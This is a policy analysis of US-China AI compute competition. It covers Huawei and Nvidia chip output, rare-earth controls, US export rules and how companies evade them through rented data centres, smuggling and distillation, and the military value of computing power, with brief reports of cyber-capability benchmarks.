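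A country's chip output in one year also differs from the computing power it already owns. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 large AI systems and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. China's share of this computing power is much larger than its share of new chips, partly because its companies had bought many Nvidia chips. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total AI supercomputer performance, and Chinese operators disclose little.

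Epoch AI doesn't expect China to close the gap by 2030. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The earlier release will help only if Huawei can also get the memory for the chip.

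Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits so that they take up less area. Huawei is trying it in phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia should have stacked circuits made with a finer process in 2028. Huawei benefits from the fact that US controls do not cover many of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

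### Matching 10,000 Nvidia chips

At four-bit arithmetic, which sacrifices precision for speed, one Nvidia B300 chip can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and one Huawei Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Huawei would therefore need 67,500 chips to match a cluster of 10,000 B300s, or 6.75 for each of Nvidia's. The table uses the faster version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, and Epoch AI's rough prices.

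| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 950DT, same raw power | Huawei 950DT, same memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 67,500 | 20,000 |
| Operations per second (quadrillions) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 40,000 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 80,000 | 270,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost of chips | $400 million | $1.35 billion | $400 million |
| Electricity | about 20 MW | about 70–100 MW | about 20–30 MW |

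The electricity figures are the least certain. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system drew about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip with networking, and that an Nvidia rack of 72 earlier chips drew about 145 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. The top of the Huawei range assumes that a 950DT needs the same 1.5 kilowatts as the older chip, and the bottom assumes 1 kilowatt because the new dies are smaller. Under these assumptions, matching Nvidia's raw computing power would take three to five times as much electricity. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can probably supply the extra electricity more easily than it can make the chips.

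When a language model writes an answer, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so raw computing power matters less. Huawei could match Nvidia on that work with 20,000 chips, at about the same price and with similar electricity use. Training a model, or reading a long document before answering, depends more on arithmetic, so Huawei would need closer to 67,500 chips. Both numbers assume that the chips perform as specified, which favors Huawei because its software leaves more of its hardware idle than Nvidia's does. The largest system Huawei plans for the Ascend 950 links 8,192 chips, so 67,500 chips would fill more than eight of these, and data moving between distant chips would often have to wait.

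Supply is a bigger obstacle than cost or electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia makes 10,000 chips in about 15 hours, while 67,500 of Huawei's 950DT chips would be a fifth of the number it can make in 2026.

### American dependence on Taiwan

The American lead depends on factories in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity and much of the packaging are still in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade of the island could cut off new chips for American data centres and for the Pentagon, whose 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned computing.

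Chips already installed would keep working, so a blockade would probably harm military AI less in the first weeks of a war than in the following years. China would lose less than the United States if TSMC stopped production. McGuire says Chinese companies no longer make their AI chips there, because US rules separated the two supply chains. A long war could still cut China off from the foreign machines, parts and materials that SMIC uses.

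### Rare earths, gallium and other Chinese inputs

China's strength is in materials. It mines about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, does 91 percent of the refining and makes 94 percent of the permanent magnets, according to bank and International Energy Agency figures in Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites a US Geological Survey estimate that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. China also mines about four fifths of the tungsten.

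An AI chip is mostly silicon and contains little of these metals. The metals matter more for chipmaking machines and for the weapons that use chips. Powerful magnets turn the motors of drones and the steering fins of missiles, gallium goes into modern radars, germanium into infrared lenses, and tungsten into armour-piercing rounds. Seck (2026) reports in *These Are The U.S. Weapons Most At Risk* that thousands of American weapon systems need rare earths and that most of the supply comes from China. The Pentagon's plan to buy huge numbers of cheap drones would add to the demand.

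China introduced its main restrictions in steps, and has since suspended some of them.

| Date | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the US, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
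| April 2025 | Licences for exports of seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, reaching products with even traces of Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Both governments responded to each other with trade restrictions. China's mineral export bans of December 2024 followed new American limits on chip exports, and its licence requirements of April 2025 followed President Trump's tariffs. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, warned that the October rules increased the risks for American weapons and chips and would give Beijing more leverage before the two presidents met. After that meeting, in South Korea, China suspended the rules for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspensions by about two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (*China extends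 suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that the export control system remains, along with the ban on sales to the US military.

The truce didn't restore normal supply. Chinese exports of dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures, were about 83 percent lower in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to tighten requirements for origin of rare-earth magnets* (2026). Dysprosium oxide cost nearly five times as much in Rotterdam as in China at the end of August. Both figures come from the website OilPrice, whose owner has a stake in a rare earth company and so gains if readers worry about shortages. Exports in a single month can also be unusual.

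Reuters found similar effects on yttrium, which manufacturers use in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines. The Western Journal's *China's Stranglehold on Rare Metal Is Wreaking Havoc*, a partisan outlet's summary of that reporting, says shipments to the United States plunged and some coating suppliers rationed their stock or stopped work for a time. The controls had by then made materials scarcer and more expensive, but a supply chain specialist told Reuters early in 2026 that engine production had not yet fallen.

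The Pentagon has since set a rule that, from 1 January 2027, will bar contractors from delivering magnets if any stage of production, from mining onwards, took place in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *Defense firms warn of Jan. 1 rare-earth magnet ban shortfall* (2026) reports that the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the contractors, surveyed its members and expects no significant American capacity for aerospace-grade material until 2028 or later. Testing and approving the new magnets would typically take another 12 to 24 months.

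The trade group has an interest in looser rules, but the Pentagon also seems to think the deadline is too early. Bloomberg reported in December that Pentagon officials had told large contractors to expect waivers in urgent cases. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines, some of them for the war with Iran, using only American and allied materials.

A shortage of magnets can hold up a missile within months, once a factory has used up its stock. A shortage of new AI chips slows the growth of Chinese computing power over years, while the old chips keep working. Beijing can therefore put pressure on Washington faster than Washington can on Beijing, and Chinese mineral controls helped persuade the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times. But the United States can eventually build refineries and magnet plants with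 decades-old technology, whereas China needs EUV machines, which only one company has managed to sell. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American policy has paid too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models and too little to energy and materials.

### Stockpiles, imports and the army's share

The production estimates leave out much of what matters for a military comparison, including stockpiles. Public data in both countries rarely cover chips that a company has made and stored, or bought and not yet installed. Epoch AI had to assume how much of the foreign memory bought in 2024 went to Huawei. It inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it calls that estimate highly speculative.

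China also gets computing power from imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its third quarter before it stopped shipments in November, although Huang, its chief executive, said in the spring that its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. If those chips were H200s at around $30,000 each, China received about 80,000 of them, which would equal more than a third of the computing power that Huawei produces in an average quarter. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, such as those in Malaysia, and counts of Chinese production or imports would not include these chips. Nvidia's output, meanwhile, overstates American computing power because the company sells to customers all over the world.

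There is no public estimate of how many chips go to either country's armed forces. The PLA laboratory's request for sixteen H100s amounted to about one fifty-thousandth of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026, so China could meet many such requests during a national shortage if it gave its army priority. The Pentagon publishes its requested spending on computing, but it buys much of its AI from companies whose data centres also serve civilians, and those companies don't report how much of that capacity the military uses.

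## Export controls and how they are evaded

US export controls are one reason Chinese companies have so much less computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the controls, says it wants to keep China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage". GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists AI, communications products, medical devices and weapons among the uses of such chips. Rules aimed at the PLA therefore mostly affect civilian companies.

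Most export controls require the exporter to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications either case by case or with a presumption of denial, which usually means it refuses them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can restrict what TSMC ships from Taiwan.

### Four years of rules and responses

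The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export chips to China if they were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. It also covered computers containing such chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its slower links to other chips put it just outside the rule.

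The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. It dropped the test of link speed and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. A manufacturer can't change the TPP by quoting speed at a different precision. At eight bits, for example, the H100 does twice as many operations per second, but each has half as many bits.

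From October 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and a second test, based on processing power relative to chip area, covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine. BIS also put two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that factories now need a licence to make chips for them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than an H100, so it is weak for training models but quite good for running them.

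In December 2024 BIS turned to the supplies that Chinese chipmakers need. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, and rules that cover more foreign-made goods. BIS also blacklisted another 140 organisations, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Chinese firms had already stocked up on memory, and Beijing responded with its mineral export bans.

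The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models (Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025)). A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covered factories such as TSMC, whose processor dies had been found in Huawei's chips. Factories now have to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Chip companies and allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, though it had no replacement ready.

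Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed direction several times in 2025. In April Washington required a licence to export it to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (RCR Wireless, *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, 2025). In the summer President Trump allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the chip and urged Chinese companies to stop ordering it (Goreja, *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*). By November Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and had told those less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign ones. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the order applied in every province.

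On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*). The H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, also falls under both limits.

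Under the licence conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen remote users, and exporters must confirm that the chips won't go to military users or weapons work, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The chips must also pass through the United States for laboratory tests, and they incur a 25 percent tariff when they arrive there (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026)), so the US government now earns revenue from sales that it had for three years considered too dangerous to allow.

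This exchange is better evidence that the two countries react to each other than their military budgets are, because the dates and many of the stated reasons are public. But it concerns trade, and several of the American rules were responses to Nvidia's redesigned chips at least as much as to anything the PLA did.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The October 2023 rule also required a licence for chips destined for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. It did not expressly cover a data centre in another country that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of American AI chips, and that data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers, apparently giving them access to chips they could not buy.

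The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to end this. The authors call AI "super intelligence" throughout, because a presidential order now requires the term. A seller of chips or servers has to work through these questions:

1. **What is the product?** The rule covers the advanced AI chips that already need a licence for China, and servers containing them.
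2. **Where is it going?** Any data centre outside the United States counts, including one in an allied country.
3. **Who uses the data centre?** The rule concerns customers whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company also counts.
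4. **How much do they get?** The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, added up over one data centre or several that share work as a single system.
5. **What does the seller know?** The seller is expected to collect the data centre's own checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation.

If the seller knows that the data centre exceeds or will exceed the limit, the sale needs a licence, which BIS decides on case by case. A data centre that begins renting above the limit after delivery needs its own authorisation, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres already over the limit had to get a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027.

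The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is low by industry standards. The National Law Review, which quotes the clause, puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, so 758 of these chips exceed the limit. For the B300, with a TPP of 54,000, 223 chips exceed it. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

Even 757 H100s are enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. Apart from its slower links to other chips, an H800 is as fast as an H100, so 757 H100s could do the same run in about five months. However, V3 is now two years old, and the reported figure excludes the experiments that came before the final run. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one model,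 which needs its chips close together, but fine for answering users' questions.

Law firms have worded the limit differently in their summaries of the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes computing power supplied to "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". If the limit applies to all Chinese customers together, two customers with 400 H100s each would exceed it. If it applies to each customer separately, they would not, and a large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese customers without a licence. Katten's wording may just be loose, but it would be useful for BIS to clarify the limit, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

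The rule has other gaps. The National Law Review concludes that it does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in American data centres, because those chips have never been exported. Computing for recommender systems, which rank products or videos, is exempt, although Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this by giving such data centres only 90 days.

The rule also restores direct control over exports to countries from which chips have tended to leak. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

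BIS may not have the legal power to impose all of its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. It used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that power but which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the doubt without predicting how a court would rule. BIS has made things harder for itself by arguing that its 2023 rule already covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves, though many of them presumably thought they were obeying the law.

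The government seems to have been split. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that BIS issued a rule written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is something agencies rarely disclose about their rules.

### Smuggling and the overseas subsidiaries

The largest public smuggling case involves servers that prosecutors value at about $2.5 billion. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March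 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023, and Sun acted as a broker and "fixer". When a Commerce Department officer came in December 2025 to inspect servers that were supposed to be in storage, Sun allegedly helped set out dummy servers because the real ones had already gone to China.

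Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal server exports. The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica).

Sun's plea establishes that a conspiracy existed, but not the $2.5 billion, which remains the prosecutors' figure. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, that sum would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips. American officials told Bloomberg in mid-2025 that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in China, according to RCR Wireless. Either the officials underestimated the total, or many of the servers arrived later, or some never reached China. Prosecutions are also a poor measure of how common smuggling is, because a rise in cases could mean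 more smuggling or better enforcement.

Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even when its overseas office places the order. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had existed since 2023. But the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure, and Reuters reported that some may have acquired Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips this way without licences. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim that subsidiaries got hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If even half that number is correct, this route brought Chinese companies more computing power than all the smuggling that prosecutors have described. Much of the buying may have been in good faith.

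After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched its leading American rivals, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government has disputed this and Moonshot has not responded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, has denied diverting chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia B300s, which far exceed the limit for licensed sales to China, turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom. It also says that in November Nvidia told data centre operators to get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies. This satisfies the 50 percent test but still allows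 Chinese companies to provide up to 49 percent of an operator's business.

### Reuters' $3 billion

To trace restricted chips in China, Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes both planned and finished installations, and it covers buildings and power systems as well as chips. NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns* carries the full report, and Baptista's *China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* lists the main projects.

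| Location | Chips named | Value in yuan | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xianyou, Fujian | H100 | 6.2 billion | Proposed, still seeking partners |
| Shaanxi | H100, H200 | 3 billion | Contract awarded for part of the project |
| Jilin | H100 and Chinese chips | 2.26 billion | Prospectus, 80 percent of the money to come from bank loans |
| Inner Mongolia | 625 H200 servers | 1.5 billion | Building reportedly under way |
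| Gansu | About 3,072 H100s and H200s | 1.16 billion | Construction contract awarded, delivery of chips unknown |
| Wuxi, Jiangsu | H800 | Not given | Running since 2025 or earlier |

The first five projects make up 14.1 billion yuan, about 60 percent of the total, and Baptista reports no chips in place at any of them. More than a quarter of the total is a single proposal whose backers are looking for partners. The facility known to be running, in Wuxi, uses H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Since January 2026 a buyer might also get a licence to import H200s, so the backers of a project that names H200s aren't necessarily planning to break the law.

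The $3.2 billion figure is therefore a much better measure of demand than of evasion. An earlier Bloomberg review had the same problem. It found plans for about 115,000 H100s and H200s in data centres in western China, but people familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle that many.

In the smallest purchase in the list, Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200 chips in October 2026. The university works closely with the PLA and is on the American blacklist, and BIS is very unlikely to have licensed the sale. Two chips matter little by themselves, but this purchase is more telling than the larger ones because it shows that somebody in China could supply a buyer whom the rules exclude completely.

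Nvidia said in August that it was effectively shut out of China's data centre market, but the research company IDC estimated that Nvidia had 34 percent of Chinese AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026. Reuters warns that the two measure different things, since Nvidia counts its direct sales and IDC's figure may include chips sold by others. Nobody has publicly accounted for the large gap between them.

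### Distillation

Besides obtaining chips, another way to get a capable model is distillation, which Chinese military researchers have already tried on American models. The Straits Times reports that American officials have accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling leading American models on an "industrial scale". China's government calls the accusations unfounded.

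Hardware controls can't stop distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, because no hardware crosses a border. The developer sends questions and receives answers as text, and an account used to collect a million answers for training can look much like the account of a business with a million customers. At $15 per million tokens (a token is a piece of a word), a million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost only $15,000. The Diffusion Rule would not have helped, since it controlled a model's parameters, which a distiller never receives.

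A company that distils another company's model still needs chips to train its own model and run it for users, but it avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Controls on chips and controls on access to models therefore support each other, and a company that is short of chips has more reason to distil. The US government could require American developers to check who their customers are, but Chinese companies could still buy access through intermediaries.

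Even if the two governments agreed on the facts, they would still have to decide which uses of distillation are improper and how to confirm an accusation. A model may answer like a rival's because it was trained directly on the rival model's answers, or only because its training data included answers that people had posted online.

### Have the controls worked?

Supporters, including the US-China commission, credit the controls with the American lead in computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect that lead. He also said China had been exploiting loopholes for years, so even supporters agree that the controls have gaps.

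A rough calculation supports the case for export controls. Before the October 2023 rule, Nvidia reported that China and the other affected countries brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue. If China had kept a 20 percent share, it would have received the equivalent of 4.6 million of the 23 million H100s that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. All Chinese designers together will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million. The rest of Nvidia's output would then be about three times China's new computing power, compared with roughly twenty times if China had only domestic chips. Licensed, rented and smuggled chips narrow the real gap somewhat. China's share might also have fallen without controls, because American cloud companies have greatly increased their orders. But even with a 10 percent share, China would have received twice what its own industry makes.

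Critics object that the controls push China to replace American chips. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the United States gains if its rival's AI industry depends on American hardware. The argument may be sound despite his obvious interest in it. By Nvidia's own count, its share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent in 2022 to zero, according to Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres*, and Huawei and Cambricon took over much of the business.

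China's government was already trying to replace foreign chips in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, seven years before the 2022 US export controls. In 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, and it later discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip when Washington was willing to allow the sales. Beijing seems to want domestic chips whatever Washington does, but the controls have probably made Chinese companies adopt them sooner. Companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's software, which they would otherwise have little reason to put up with, and their engineers then spend their time improving it.

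Export controls have hurt American companies, but the damage is easy to overstate. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on the H20 in one quarter and has lost a market it once dominated. As long as it can sell nearly every chip it makes, though, other customers will buy the ones that don't go to China. The losses would be much larger if demand elsewhere fell or if Huawei began to win customers in other countries.

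Nobody can observe a China without controls, so the dispute comes down to which indirect evidence would tell the two accounts apart. Some of it could be collected now:

- **Prices.** If a restricted Nvidia chip costs far more in China than in Singapore, the controls are biting. If the prices are close, chips are getting through in quantity. A regular survey of dealers would be worth more than another indictment.
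- **Purchases when sales are legal.** Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in a single quarter of 2026 suggests that Chinese companies still preferred American chips after four years of controls, even with their government pressing them to buy at home. If they had turned the H200 down when free to buy it, substitution would look nearly complete.
- **Differences between products.** Washington has controlled memory since December 2024 and still leaves many chip-bonding machines alone. If controls speed up substitution, Chinese suppliers should gain ground faster in memory than in bonding. So far China has bought more of the foreign bonding machines, which fits the critics' account, but two products are a small sample, and Washington chose to control the one in which China was weakest.

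Of these, the purchases are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the controls have a large effect on how much computing power China has today. They don't show how large the effect will be in ten years. The two sides could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the policy. Those who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive can accept faster Chinese substitution in exchange for a delay, while those who expect a long competition have reason to worry that the controls are helping Huawei improve its chips.

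## Whether more computing power means more military power

Export controls have probably cut China's computing power a great deal. Washington adopted them to slow the PLA, but having fewer chips does not necessarily make an army much weaker. The effect depends on what the PLA would do with the chips and on whether a shortage of chips is what limits it.

### Training, running and carrying a model

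Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands or more of the newest chips linked together, and developers using weaker chips need more of them. Replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Those 300,000 chips would provide more than a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

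Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the chips can be older as long as they have enough memory. DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight of Nvidia's H20 chips together hold 768 gigabytes. According to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, the PLA sought at least eight H20s to run R1 in three requests, and four RTX 6000 graphics cards for a decision support system in another.

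Newer models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fills 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more chips for running it (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). If the PLA gave 100 headquarters a copy each, on 64 chips of the B300 class, it would need 6,400 B300s, or between 12,800 and 43,200 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, depending on whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed. Those Ascends would be 1 to 3 percent of the AI chips Huawei may make this year. The share would grow quickly if thousands of officers and automated agents used the models all day.

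A drone or missile has little weight, cooling or electricity to spare. A desktop graphics card draws hundreds of watts, while a small module such as Nvidia's Jetson, which the PLA wanted for a 33-pound robot dog, typically draws tens. Such a module can run only small models, and many of those work on ordinary chips. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, notes that computer vision in particular often doesn't need advanced chips. Small models also keep improving. According to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Those cards are still too big for a small drone, so the models it can run will be further behind.

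### How chips could help the PLA

The best argument for the controls is that anything that slows Chinese AI companies should also slow the PLA, even if the PLA buys no American chips itself. McFaul and Bresnick point out that companies, not the Chinese government, seem to train China's most capable models, many of them on American-designed chips. The PLA then adopts the models, as its tenders for DeepSeek systems show. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, has accused Nvidia of giving DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

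Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at China's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree" (The Jerusalem Post). He added that his side was determined to close the gap.

The argument's weak point is that models cross borders much more easily than chips. A Chinese company can train a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and the PLA can run it in Beijing on Huawei chips. China also does not need American chips for every model. Bresnick notes that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has trained a model on domestic chips.

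Computing power also limits how much AI a country can use at once. RAND compares chips to factory lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still produce one excellent product, but it can't make many different products or make them in large numbers. The Asia Society, an American institute that wants tighter controls, sees DeepSeek's frequent service problems as a sign of strain. It argues that to run AI, Chinese companies need huge numbers of decent chips more than they need the newest ones.

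Several kinds of military work can use more computing power. Bresnick names sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture, along with language models and decision support. More satellites and drones produce more images, and a model has to process each one. More computing power also lets researchers run more simulated battles, each producing training data. Physics simulations may not need the newest AI chips. Calculating how radar waves reflect off an aircraft often requires 64-bit arithmetic, which these chips do slowly compared with their advertised speeds, so an ordinary supercomputer may work as well.

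The clearest measurements come from cyber operations. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the longest hacking tasks a model could complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time human experts would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With five times the computing, the model could complete tasks more than three times as long.

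Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $460,000, less than two servers with eight H100s each. A real network would need more attempts, and the listed price may not cover the true cost. Even so, a national chip shortage would hardly stop a military hacking unit from making attempts on this scale. More tokens also don't always help. In AISI's test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger Anthropic model until step 11 and then stalled.

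### What Jensen Huang claimed

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told CNN in July 2025 that Americans need not worry about the PLA using their chips, because it couldn't rely on a supply that "can be limited at any time". He also said there was "plenty of computing power in China already", including hundreds of supercomputers (Euronews (2025)). Nvidia had a lot to gain if Washington believed him, since China had provided 13 percent of its sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025 (Semafor). In June, Huang had said that the goals of the export controls "are not being achieved" (Fortune (2025)).

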